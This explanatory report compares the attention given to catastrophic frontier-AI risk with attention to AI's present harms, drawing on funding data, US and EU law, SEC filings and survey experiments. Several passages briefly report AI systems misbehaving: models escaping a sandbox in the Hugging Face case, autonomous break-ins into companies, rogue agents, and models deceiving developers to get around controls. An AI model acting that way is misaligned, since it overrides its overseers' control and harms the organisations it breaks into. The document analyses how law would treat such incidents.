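| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Wider safety practice, through Google's AI Principles |

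None of the three lists includes discrimination, pollution or working conditions. Some other companies do include discrimination. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's framework, which lists discrimination "at scale" beside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Silva notes that Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

The big three's frameworks were never meant to list all of a company's concerns, so the omission of a risk isn't a flaw in the framework or evidence that the company ignores that risk. Anthropic describes its policy as a plan for catastrophic risks and adds that those are not the only risks it considers important. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains where the company addresses persuasion after removing it from the framework.

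The choice of document still matters, because different documents bind different people. A usage policy mostly restricts customers. It can forbid a landlord to use a chatbot to screen out tenants by race, but it can't control how much electricity a data centre uses or how much the people who label the data are paid. A framework restricts the developer, at least on paper. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks. None of the three companies' frameworks has a comparable threshold for a model that treats Black job applicants worse than white ones.

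Naming a risk also does not guarantee action. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Legal requirements can also lead a company to cover a risk it had removed from its own framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, which covers harmful manipulation, to meet new requirements in California and the EU. An analyst who read only the Preparedness Framework would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had no severe-risk plan for manipulation.

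### Money

Funding figures are the weakest of the four measures. The most useful recent list is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026 for people seeking grants. Its entries for 2025 total about $550 million, of which $400 million came from one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Its forecasts for 2026 total roughly $1.8 billion.

Many of the entries are best guesses. The $350 million forecast for Longview Philanthropy, for example, is double the growth in its published total during the first half of the year. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The list also leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety, which could change the total a great deal. The definition of safety is loose too. The OpenAI Foundation is listed at $250 million for 2026, and the programme that the digest counts as safety also covers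 AI's effect on young people.

The digest gives $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which sorted 89 recipients by looking at their websites, put the fund's total at $34 million and AI's share at 86%, or about $29 million. The digest therefore seems to have counted the whole fund as AI safety. Growth is harder to measure because the estimate of about $40 million for 2019, cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, covered only effective altruists, who try to direct donations to where they do the most good.

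There seems to be no comparable total for work on present harms. Marsh's figure of roughly €2 million a year describes a single European fund, so it isn't comparable with the $550 million, which covers most philanthropy for AI safety. Work on present harms also draws on university salaries, regulators' budgets and companies' own moderation and legal teams, and nobody adds those up under one heading. Philanthropists very probably give more to AI safety than to work on AI's present harms, but the ratio can't be calculated from the available figures.

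### Why both complaints look true

People who work on catastrophic risk have their own complaint, that almost nobody else works on it. They compare their field with the effort to make AI more capable, because they think that effort creates the danger and safety work has to keep up with it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting that May, called for investment in safety research to keep pace with advances in capability. It noted that the year's investment in AI was on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy. The thirtieth-largest economy produces roughly half a trillion dollars a year, so even $1.8 billion for safety would be less than 0.4% of that.

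Critics of the frontier focus compare safety with ethics instead. Silva's counts support either side, depending on the denominator.

| Share | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers among safety and ethics papers | 10% | 51% |
| Safety papers among all accepted papers | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Ethics papers among all accepted papers | 4.6% | 6.0% |

A critic can use the top row to argue that safety grew from a minor topic to the majority of research on AI's harms in five years. A safety researcher can answer with the row below it, which shows that more than nine papers in ten are about something else. Counting only the 28 papers mainly about catastrophic topics makes the safety researcher's case look even stronger, because they are 0.04% of everything the ten conferences accepted in six years.

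The critics' comparison is the right way to judge how researchers divide their attention between harms, but it has a serious flaw. It treats all safety research as research on catastrophe, when most of it concerns how models work and where they are weak, and may help with everyday failures too. The comparison with all AI research is the right way to judge whether people who build AI give enough attention to its dangers. On that question the two camps share a grievance, since about 88% of the papers accepted in 2025 belonged to neither safety nor ethics.

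AI safety and AI ethics researchers both warn that the world invests too little in preventing harm from AI, but they rarely act on this concern together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, traced co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field.

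## How to check which harms laws and company filings cover

Critics of the frontier focus also claim that rules for the most capable models leave other harms uncovered. An analyst can test this by counting the risks that official documents mention, or by working out which law applies to particular harms. Counting gives a quick overview, while working through particular harms shows whether a risk that is mentioned comes with any legal duty. Company filings are a separate check, because US securities law requires companies to tell investors about their important risks.

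### Breadth and depth in US federal documents

Breadth is the share of documents that mention a risk. Depth is the share of those documents that also set out measures against it. A bill that only lists discrimination as a concern adds to breadth, while one that orders agencies to test hiring software for bias, and describes how, adds to both.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measures both mentions and good coverage of harms in 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, and include proposed and enacted laws, executive orders and agency papers. A language model scored each document on each of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. A few sentences without specific measures counted as a mention, and measures with clear procedures, usually at least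 a paragraph long, counted as good coverage. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5.3% |
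| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19.4% |

These figures suggest that Washington doesn't write mainly about runaway AI. Misalignment, which was central to the laboratories' warnings in September, appears in as few documents as environmental harm. Dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make weapons, appear more often than discrimination, but almost as many documents set out measures against discrimination as against dangerous capabilities. The most frequent topics after security are governance failure, unreliable systems and competitive pressure, which concern ordinary AI as much as frontier models.

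The critics have a stronger case on slow economic and social harms. Only two documents in six years set out measures against environmental harm, one against the concentration of power, and none against the devaluation of human work.

The paper's main table lists 160 documents that mention fraud and 112 that mention cyberattacks and weapons, but its appendix swaps the definitions of the two categories. It is therefore unclear which number belongs to which risk.

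Hung and colleagues also looked for economic sectors that the documents neglect, and found the largest gap between expert-rated vulnerability and coverage in finance. A panel of 272 experts, surveyed for a separate MIT study, gave finance a median vulnerability rating of 5 out of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 of the 684 documents mention finance. The researchers calculate the gap for each risk by converting the panel's rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracting the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. For example, if the panel rates finance at 5 for a risk and a quarter of the documents on that risk mention finance, the gap is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

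Hung and colleagues use the gaps only to rank sectors. The figure of 0.75 doesn't measure how much regulation is missing, because nobody would expect every document about a risk to discuss banks. Even the ranking may reflect what AGORA collects more than how well the law protects a bank's customers. AGORA usually leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, and finance is already heavily regulated, so those customers may have a good deal of protection that the archive doesn't show. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators were applying existing rules on credit, housing, jobs and public benefits to automated systems years before ChatGPT. A lender that turns people down because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a model makes the decision.

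Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in great detail without penalising anyone who ignores it. Hung and colleagues weight every document equally, so a section of a flood-monitoring act about a hydrology fellowship counts as much as a major executive order. The classification is also somewhat uncertain, because the project that produced it had compared language models with human reviewers on only six documents.

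### How AI laws set their scope

Laws on frontier models usually use a compute threshold, a revenue threshold and a definition of catastrophic risk to determine whom they bind. Counting documents can't show whom a law binds.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law applies special rules to a model. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or about 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup>, operations, just over the threshold.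 To qualify, the model must also be general in its output and adaptable to many tasks.

Developers who train a model above the compute threshold must publish basic information about it when they release it and report critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A single airliner crash can exceed the casualty threshold, which is far below the million deaths that count as catastrophic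 elsewhere in this discussion.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The main difference is the deadline for reporting incidents. California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours after determining that one has occurred, according to the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

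Legislators mostly narrowed California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act through amendments. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments to SB 53 raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. But legislators also broadened the bill by lowering the casualty threshold, which was more than 100 deaths in an earlier draft analysed by a California State Assembly committee. New York cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

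The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Systemic risk is also broader than California's catastrophic risk, because it includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit, policing and welfare, apply however small the model is.

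The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which are the ones that address the critics' concerns. The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved their start for most listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses affected. For AI in regulated products, such as toys, the duties start on August 2, 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant start date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

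The duties on general-purpose models still apply, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes. At the end of 2026, Europe's rules for the makers of large models are in force and most of its rules for everyday high-risk systems are not. This is good evidence of a legal gap, but not evidence that alarm about frontier models caused it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards, late preparation by national authorities and a heavier burden on companies than expected. The same regulation also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect on December 2, 2026, so lawmakers dealt with this everyday harm faster than they dealt with hiring or policing.

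### The case for and against compute thresholds

Wang and colleagues give arguments for and against using computation thresholds to decide which developers a law covers. In favor, they note that computation is easy to measure, so a developer can work out whether the law applies and a regulator can check. A threshold also exempts most companies and allows a government to act before anyone releases a dangerous model. Awarding compensation after harm occurs works for a faulty loan decision, but it would be useless after a pandemic. They compare catastrophic AI risks with nuclear safety, where governments control materials and facilities in advance because they couldn't undo a meltdown.

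Their main objection is that the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to how people will use it. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen tenants, so a rule about the model has to ignore the details that make each use risky and tends to be broad and shallow. A threshold also misses harmful systems that take little computation to train, such as misinformation bots, and can include harmless ones that need a lot, such as climate models. California largely avoids the second problem by applying its threshold only to models that are general in their output.

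Computation thresholds also become outdated as developers find ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Companies can change their methods to avoid them, too. When the EU put strict rules on crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which may be just as risky. A developer might likewise look for a training method that stays below the threshold without making the model any safer.

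Wang and colleagues would keep rules based on technical properties for cases where rules about use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Such rules suit AI help with biological weapons much better than unfair tenant screening, which regulators can address through the landlord. They can also apply to technology other than frontier models. For example, some American state and local governments have banned facial recognition, a specialised technology, because they consider it too dangerous for officials to use.

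California and New York don't use computation to filter for AI harm in general, so most of these objections don't apply to their laws. The one that does is that a small model might help cause a catastrophe. California's SB 53 acknowledges that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

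### Which harms would trigger a report

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require reports of critical safety incidents. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. These are incidents that lead directly or indirectly to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

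| Case | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A fraud score wrongly stops someone's benefits | No | Probably, once the high-risk rules apply |
| Police arrest the wrong person after a face match | No | Probably, once the high-risk rules apply |
| Someone uses a small biological model to help make a weapon | No | Probably not |
| A user dies by suicide after conversations with a chatbot | Almost certainly not | Probably, if a model with systemic risk contributed to the death |
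| A model under test breaks into a company and does little damage | Probably not | Unclear |

The benefit-fraud score and the police face match fall outside both state laws because neither system is a frontier model. In the EU, both uses can count as high-risk, and wrongly taking away someone's income or liberty may well breach fundamental-rights law. But the reporting duty depends on the high-risk classification rules, which don't apply until December 2027. An authority that already uses such a system may have until August 2030. Until then, the person affected must rely on ordinary law, such as an appeal against the benefits decision or a claim for wrongful arrest. These may lead to a remedy, but they don't require the software's provider to report the failure to an AI regulator.

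None of the three laws covers the biological model. If it has three billion parameters and trains on a trillion tokens of genetic data, the same formula gives about 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, more than 5,000 times below California's threshold and about 550 times below the EU's. The model also does only one kind of task, designing biological sequences isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. If the weapon killed thousands of people, other laws would certainly apply, but none of these three would require the developer to report the model's part in the attack.

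SB 53's definition of catastrophe excludes harm that builds up one person at a time, as the chatbot case shows. One death is not a catastrophe under the law, even if the chatbot runs on a frontier model. A thousand deaths after a thousand separate conversations wouldn't be one either, because the casualties must come from a single incident. SB 53 does cover a single death caused by loss of control of a model, but a chatbot that gives a user terrible answers hasn't escaped control in the usual sense. The EU's rules for the largest models are broader and could cover the death, though it may be difficult to prove that the chatbot contributed to it. New York addresses the danger through a different law, which requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of self-harm, according to MultiState's *AI Policy Overview New York*. A protocol may save lives, but it doesn't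 give the state data on how often conversations go wrong.

California's law, SB 53, probably wouldn't have required reports of most of the break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026. Those incidents caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if the behaviour demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. The Hugging Face case comes closest, since OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, but the law would still require evidence that they deceived OpenAI while escaping. New York's final text has a similar clause on deception, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki.

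An earlier version of the RAISE Act might have covered the break-ins. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a model's autonomous behaviour could be reportable under that version if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The EU Act would cover the break-ins only if they did serious damage or breached laws such as those on personal data. The two state laws leave out ordinary harms, as the critics say, and also the kind of early warning that worries Amodei and Pachocki.

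Reported incidents may not become public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and, starting in 2027, will publish only anonymised, aggregated information. EU providers of high-risk systems will report to the authorities, so researchers who want to count AI harms will still depend heavily on journalists.

### What companies tell investors

US securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to publish their material risks, including any from AI. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. Companies can face legal liability for misleading statements, so their filings should be more reliable than their publicity.

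*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked whether companies had disclosed the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. It used 9,001 incidents from three public databases, which depend mostly on news reports, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the filings' risk warnings into the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare a company's disclosures before the incident with its next regular filing.

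In half of these cases (950), the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 845 it disclosed the risk both times, in 99 only afterwards and in seven only beforehand. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about harmful content. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in its filings before or after the incident.

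Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes of driver-assistance software, security flaws and false answers, but for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms (disinformation, surveillance, damage to the information people share, and concentration of power). This gap is not just due to some companies disclosing more than others, since Alphabet had disclosed the risk beforehand for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

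The figure of 50% is less stable. It depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks, and falls to 42% if they use the MIT repository's seven broad domains and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts as disclosure. It also obscures a rapid fall in the undisclosed share, from 68% of incidents in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that harmed groups or society, the share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since, but for social system harms it fell only from 99% to 96%.

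Companies may disclose a risk in very little text. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. When an incident was of a type they had already disclosed, companies mostly left the warning unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that risk.

Allmendinger and colleagues explain the pattern through financial materiality, the principle that companies need to disclose only risks that matter to investors. A car crash can lead to a recall, and a person who suffers discrimination can sue. No particular person can sue over a decline in the quality of public debate, so the company may never pay for it. The explanation also fits fraud. Companies failed to disclose the risk in 42% of fraud incidents. Many fraud incidents involved scammers who used AI to deceive people on a company's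 platform, so the victims bore the loss.

Impact materiality instead covers harm that a company's activities do to other people, even if the company never pays for it. Double materiality requires companies to report both kinds of risk, so Alphabet would have to consider the Turkish news sites' lost readers as well as its own lost revenue. European sustainability reporting already uses double materiality, but none of its ten topics is specifically about AI.

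By this measure, filings cover cyberattacks, weapons and failures of ordinary driver-assistance software fairly well, but they omit harms to the public at large. The division between covered and omitted harms is therefore not one between frontier models and other systems. The study can't show how the best-known laboratories would compare, because it leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

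Allmendinger and colleagues favour adding impact materiality, and there is some evidence that disclosure changes behaviour. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But safety records are specific numbers, whereas a duty to describe risks can produce warnings that apply to every company. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the warnings became less useful for predicting breaches. Filings for investors are also an odd place to report harms that will never affect investors. Regulators could instead make those harms expensive for companies. The EU AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, which most investors would consider material.

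## Testing whether concern about frontier AI displaces other concerns

The displacement argument holds that warnings that AI might kill everyone help to cause the gaps in news coverage, research and law, though the gaps could exist without such warnings. The science writer Philip Ball made this charge in the title of a September 2026 piece, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Four days earlier, Marcus (2026) had complained in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant attention to the end of the world was making AI's real harms worse.

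*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the argument more carefully. In its version, attention and resources are limited, so time spent on hypothetical catastrophes takes away from addressing harms that AI already causes. It also cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who adds that companies have a motive to talk about extinction, because doing so lets them look responsible and eases the pressure on them to deal with present harm.

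The displacement argument is strongest when it concerns limited resources, such as a committee's hearing days, a foundation's budget or a newspaper's staff. Frontier AI could take these resources from work on discrimination or pollution even if people still care about those problems. Displacement could occur in one of these institutions and not another, so the claim needs separate evidence for each.

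| Whose attention | What is scarce | Evidence of displacement |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Worry and willingness to act | People who hear extinction warnings care less about present harms than similar people who don't |
| Legislators | Hearing days, staff time, room in a bill | Offices that hear the warnings do less about present harms than similar offices that don't |
| Funders | Grant budgets | Money for catastrophic risk would otherwise have gone to work on present harms |
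| Journalists | Space, airtime and reporters | Editors drop or shorten stories about present harms when extinction is in the news |

### Three experiments on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether concern about existential risk from AI displaces the public's concern about its immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

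One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

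Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. In the first study, they rated AI's capability to cause each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this combined two questions, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In the third study, they asked all three questions.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted P value accounts for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

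| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
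| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are increases, though only the first is clearly different from zero. The one decrease is the best evidence for the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, and the result only just missed the usual significance cutoff of 0.05. The third study did not reproduce it. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall that large. A simple average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.15 points, which would be small even if it were real.

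Some people who had made the distraction argument have given it up. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called the paper a good opportunity to admit he had been wrong. He had changed his position more than a year earlier. He also doubts the version of the argument about policy, because campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since 2023.

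The experiments provide little evidence about that second version. They measured opinions straight after a few minutes' reading, so they can't show what months of alarming coverage would do. The participants came from a paid online panel, and a member of Congress or a foundation's programme officer may respond differently. Participants could also rate every risk a nine, whereas someone dividing a budget has to choose among them. Finding out what happens when an editor runs a story on extinction instead of one on bias requires comparing the extinction group with the group that read about present harms, because the control group read nothing.

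In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple displacement effect in individuals, but leave open whether displacement occurs in institutional agendas, funding and regulation. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

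### What followed the warnings of 2023 and 2026

For institutions, the best available evidence is what they did after earlier warnings. Extinction risk from AI first became a major public topic in the spring of 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several hundred scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk. The warnings do not seem to have crowded out other concerns in Washington. The Biden administration's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called the order quite comprehensive. Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference.

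The Bletchley summit fits the displacement argument better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophe-related subjects, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers replied that other international and national processes were already dealing with those harms. A summit on global risks would also naturally give more time to catastrophe than to other harms.

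Funding for work on present harms did not obviously fall either. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants to groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League in 2023, and on November 1 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics held steady or rose after the spring. But interest in all AI topics was growing that year, and these topics might have grown faster without the warnings. This evidence makes a collapse in funding or interest implausible but doesn't rule out a modest loss.

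Critics of the focus on catastrophic risk have some evidence of its influence. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, point out that Coefficient Giving had directed $336 million to AI safety, and that its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. A year later, Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's AI forums. This shows that people worried about catastrophe had access to legislators, but not that the forums neglected other concerns as a result. The forums included sessions on the workforce, elections and privacy.

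Large sums for catastrophic risk are limited as evidence in the same way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute as a sign of growing concern about extinction. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the money in 2021, before the surge of warnings. Nobody knows whether he would otherwise have paid for audits of welfare software. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so if its AI safety grants displace anything, it may be spending on those causes.

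Nobody appears to have repeated the Zurich experiments since the warnings of September 2026, but polls offer a rough substitute. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In a new Quinnipiac survey published on September 30, the figure was 53%, even though 73% were now concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The two-point change is well within the polls' margin of error. If each poll had a margin of about 3.3 points, the margin on the difference would be about 4.7, so the polls could have missed a small fall. The question also covers daily life in general and might miss a loss of interest in one harm, such as wrongful arrests.

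Politicians also kept talking about other harms. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, the Texas congressman Greg Casar launched a plan to protect jobs while rogue AI agents were in the news, and said voters' number one concern about AI was the economic future.

The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) describes a case in which present harms displaced coverage of extinction risk, rather than the reverse. In May 2026, its writer met Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Soares was baffled that so few journalists covered the subject. The writer didn't cover it either, because mass unemployment and the politics of data centres seemed more pressing, and returned to it only after the summer's break-ins. One reporter's choice proves little about journalism as a whole.

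### Which warnings make people act

Concern doesn't always lead to action, so a warning could affect what people campaign for without changing their opinions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey of 1,063 Americans, held on October 20 and 21, 2025, used 18 messages, three on each of six themes.

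The survey used maximum difference scaling, which forces respondents to choose between messages instead of rating each one separately. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions and so saw each message a little over three times on average. A message that people pick as most and least compelling equally often scores about zero.

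Messages about jobs did best, followed by the three about children, which performed the most consistently of any theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and its highest rank was fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health scored low largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme scored about zero.

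Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State, and they want the public to press for rules on AI. They describe themselves as part of the AI safety community, whose members were moved to act by warnings of mortal danger. The poor result for existential risk is more credible because it contradicts their own experience, but they also have a campaign strategy to promote. Three messages cover few of the ways to talk about extinction, and calling a message compelling takes much less effort than writing to a senator.

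The test can't detect displacement, because under forced choice a message can gain support only by taking it from another. The results may still affect how campaigners behave, since those who mainly fear extinction and believe the results have a reason to talk about jobs and children. That would bring more attention to present harms, although critics may object if campaigners then use that attention to win rules aimed mainly at preventing catastrophe.

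### Why some risks attract attention

Research on other hazards partly explains why extinction gets so much attention, even if it is a poor campaign message. In studies that the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised in 1987, people rated dozens of hazards on characteristics such as whether they were new, voluntary or fatal. The ratings fell into two main groups. One, which Slovic called dread, combines a lack of control with catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. The other, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted the government to regulate it strictly. In one comparison, American students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th because their ratings followed annual deaths much more closely.

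An AI system that escapes human control would rank high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Exhaust from a data centre's generators is familiar, and any deaths it causes are hard to trace. The theory therefore predicts more alarm about loss of control, even if pollution has killed more people so far. This prediction doesn't make the alarm irrational, because loss of control could be catastrophic, and annual deaths are a poor guide to the risk of something that has never happened.

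Other features of human psychology make it harder for extinction to hold people's attention. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that people avoid reminders of their own death and pay more attention to risks they can connect with their own lives. They also cite the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, but rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Unlike extinction, these stories had a named victim and parents whom readers could imagine being, though the timing alone does not show that the stories caused the rise.

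Extinction makes a good story, which may help it attract attention. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one humanities scholar praised the vivid tales in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, who are both well known for writing about the subject, but added that being easy to talk about didn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. Experts can also be swayed by how prominent a risk is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the survey of 272 experts behind the sector ratings discussed earlier, found that overreliance and unsafe use ranked 8th among experts' top concerns but 20th by severity, and suggests that salience may be one reason. If so, salience drew attention towards an everyday harm in this case.

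News organisations then spread and reinforce these preferences. In a study of agenda setting, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues they considered most important almost perfectly matched those the news covered most. This correlation can't show whether the news influenced the voters or followed them, but in later experiments that changed what people watched, viewers considered an issue more important after seeing more coverage of it.

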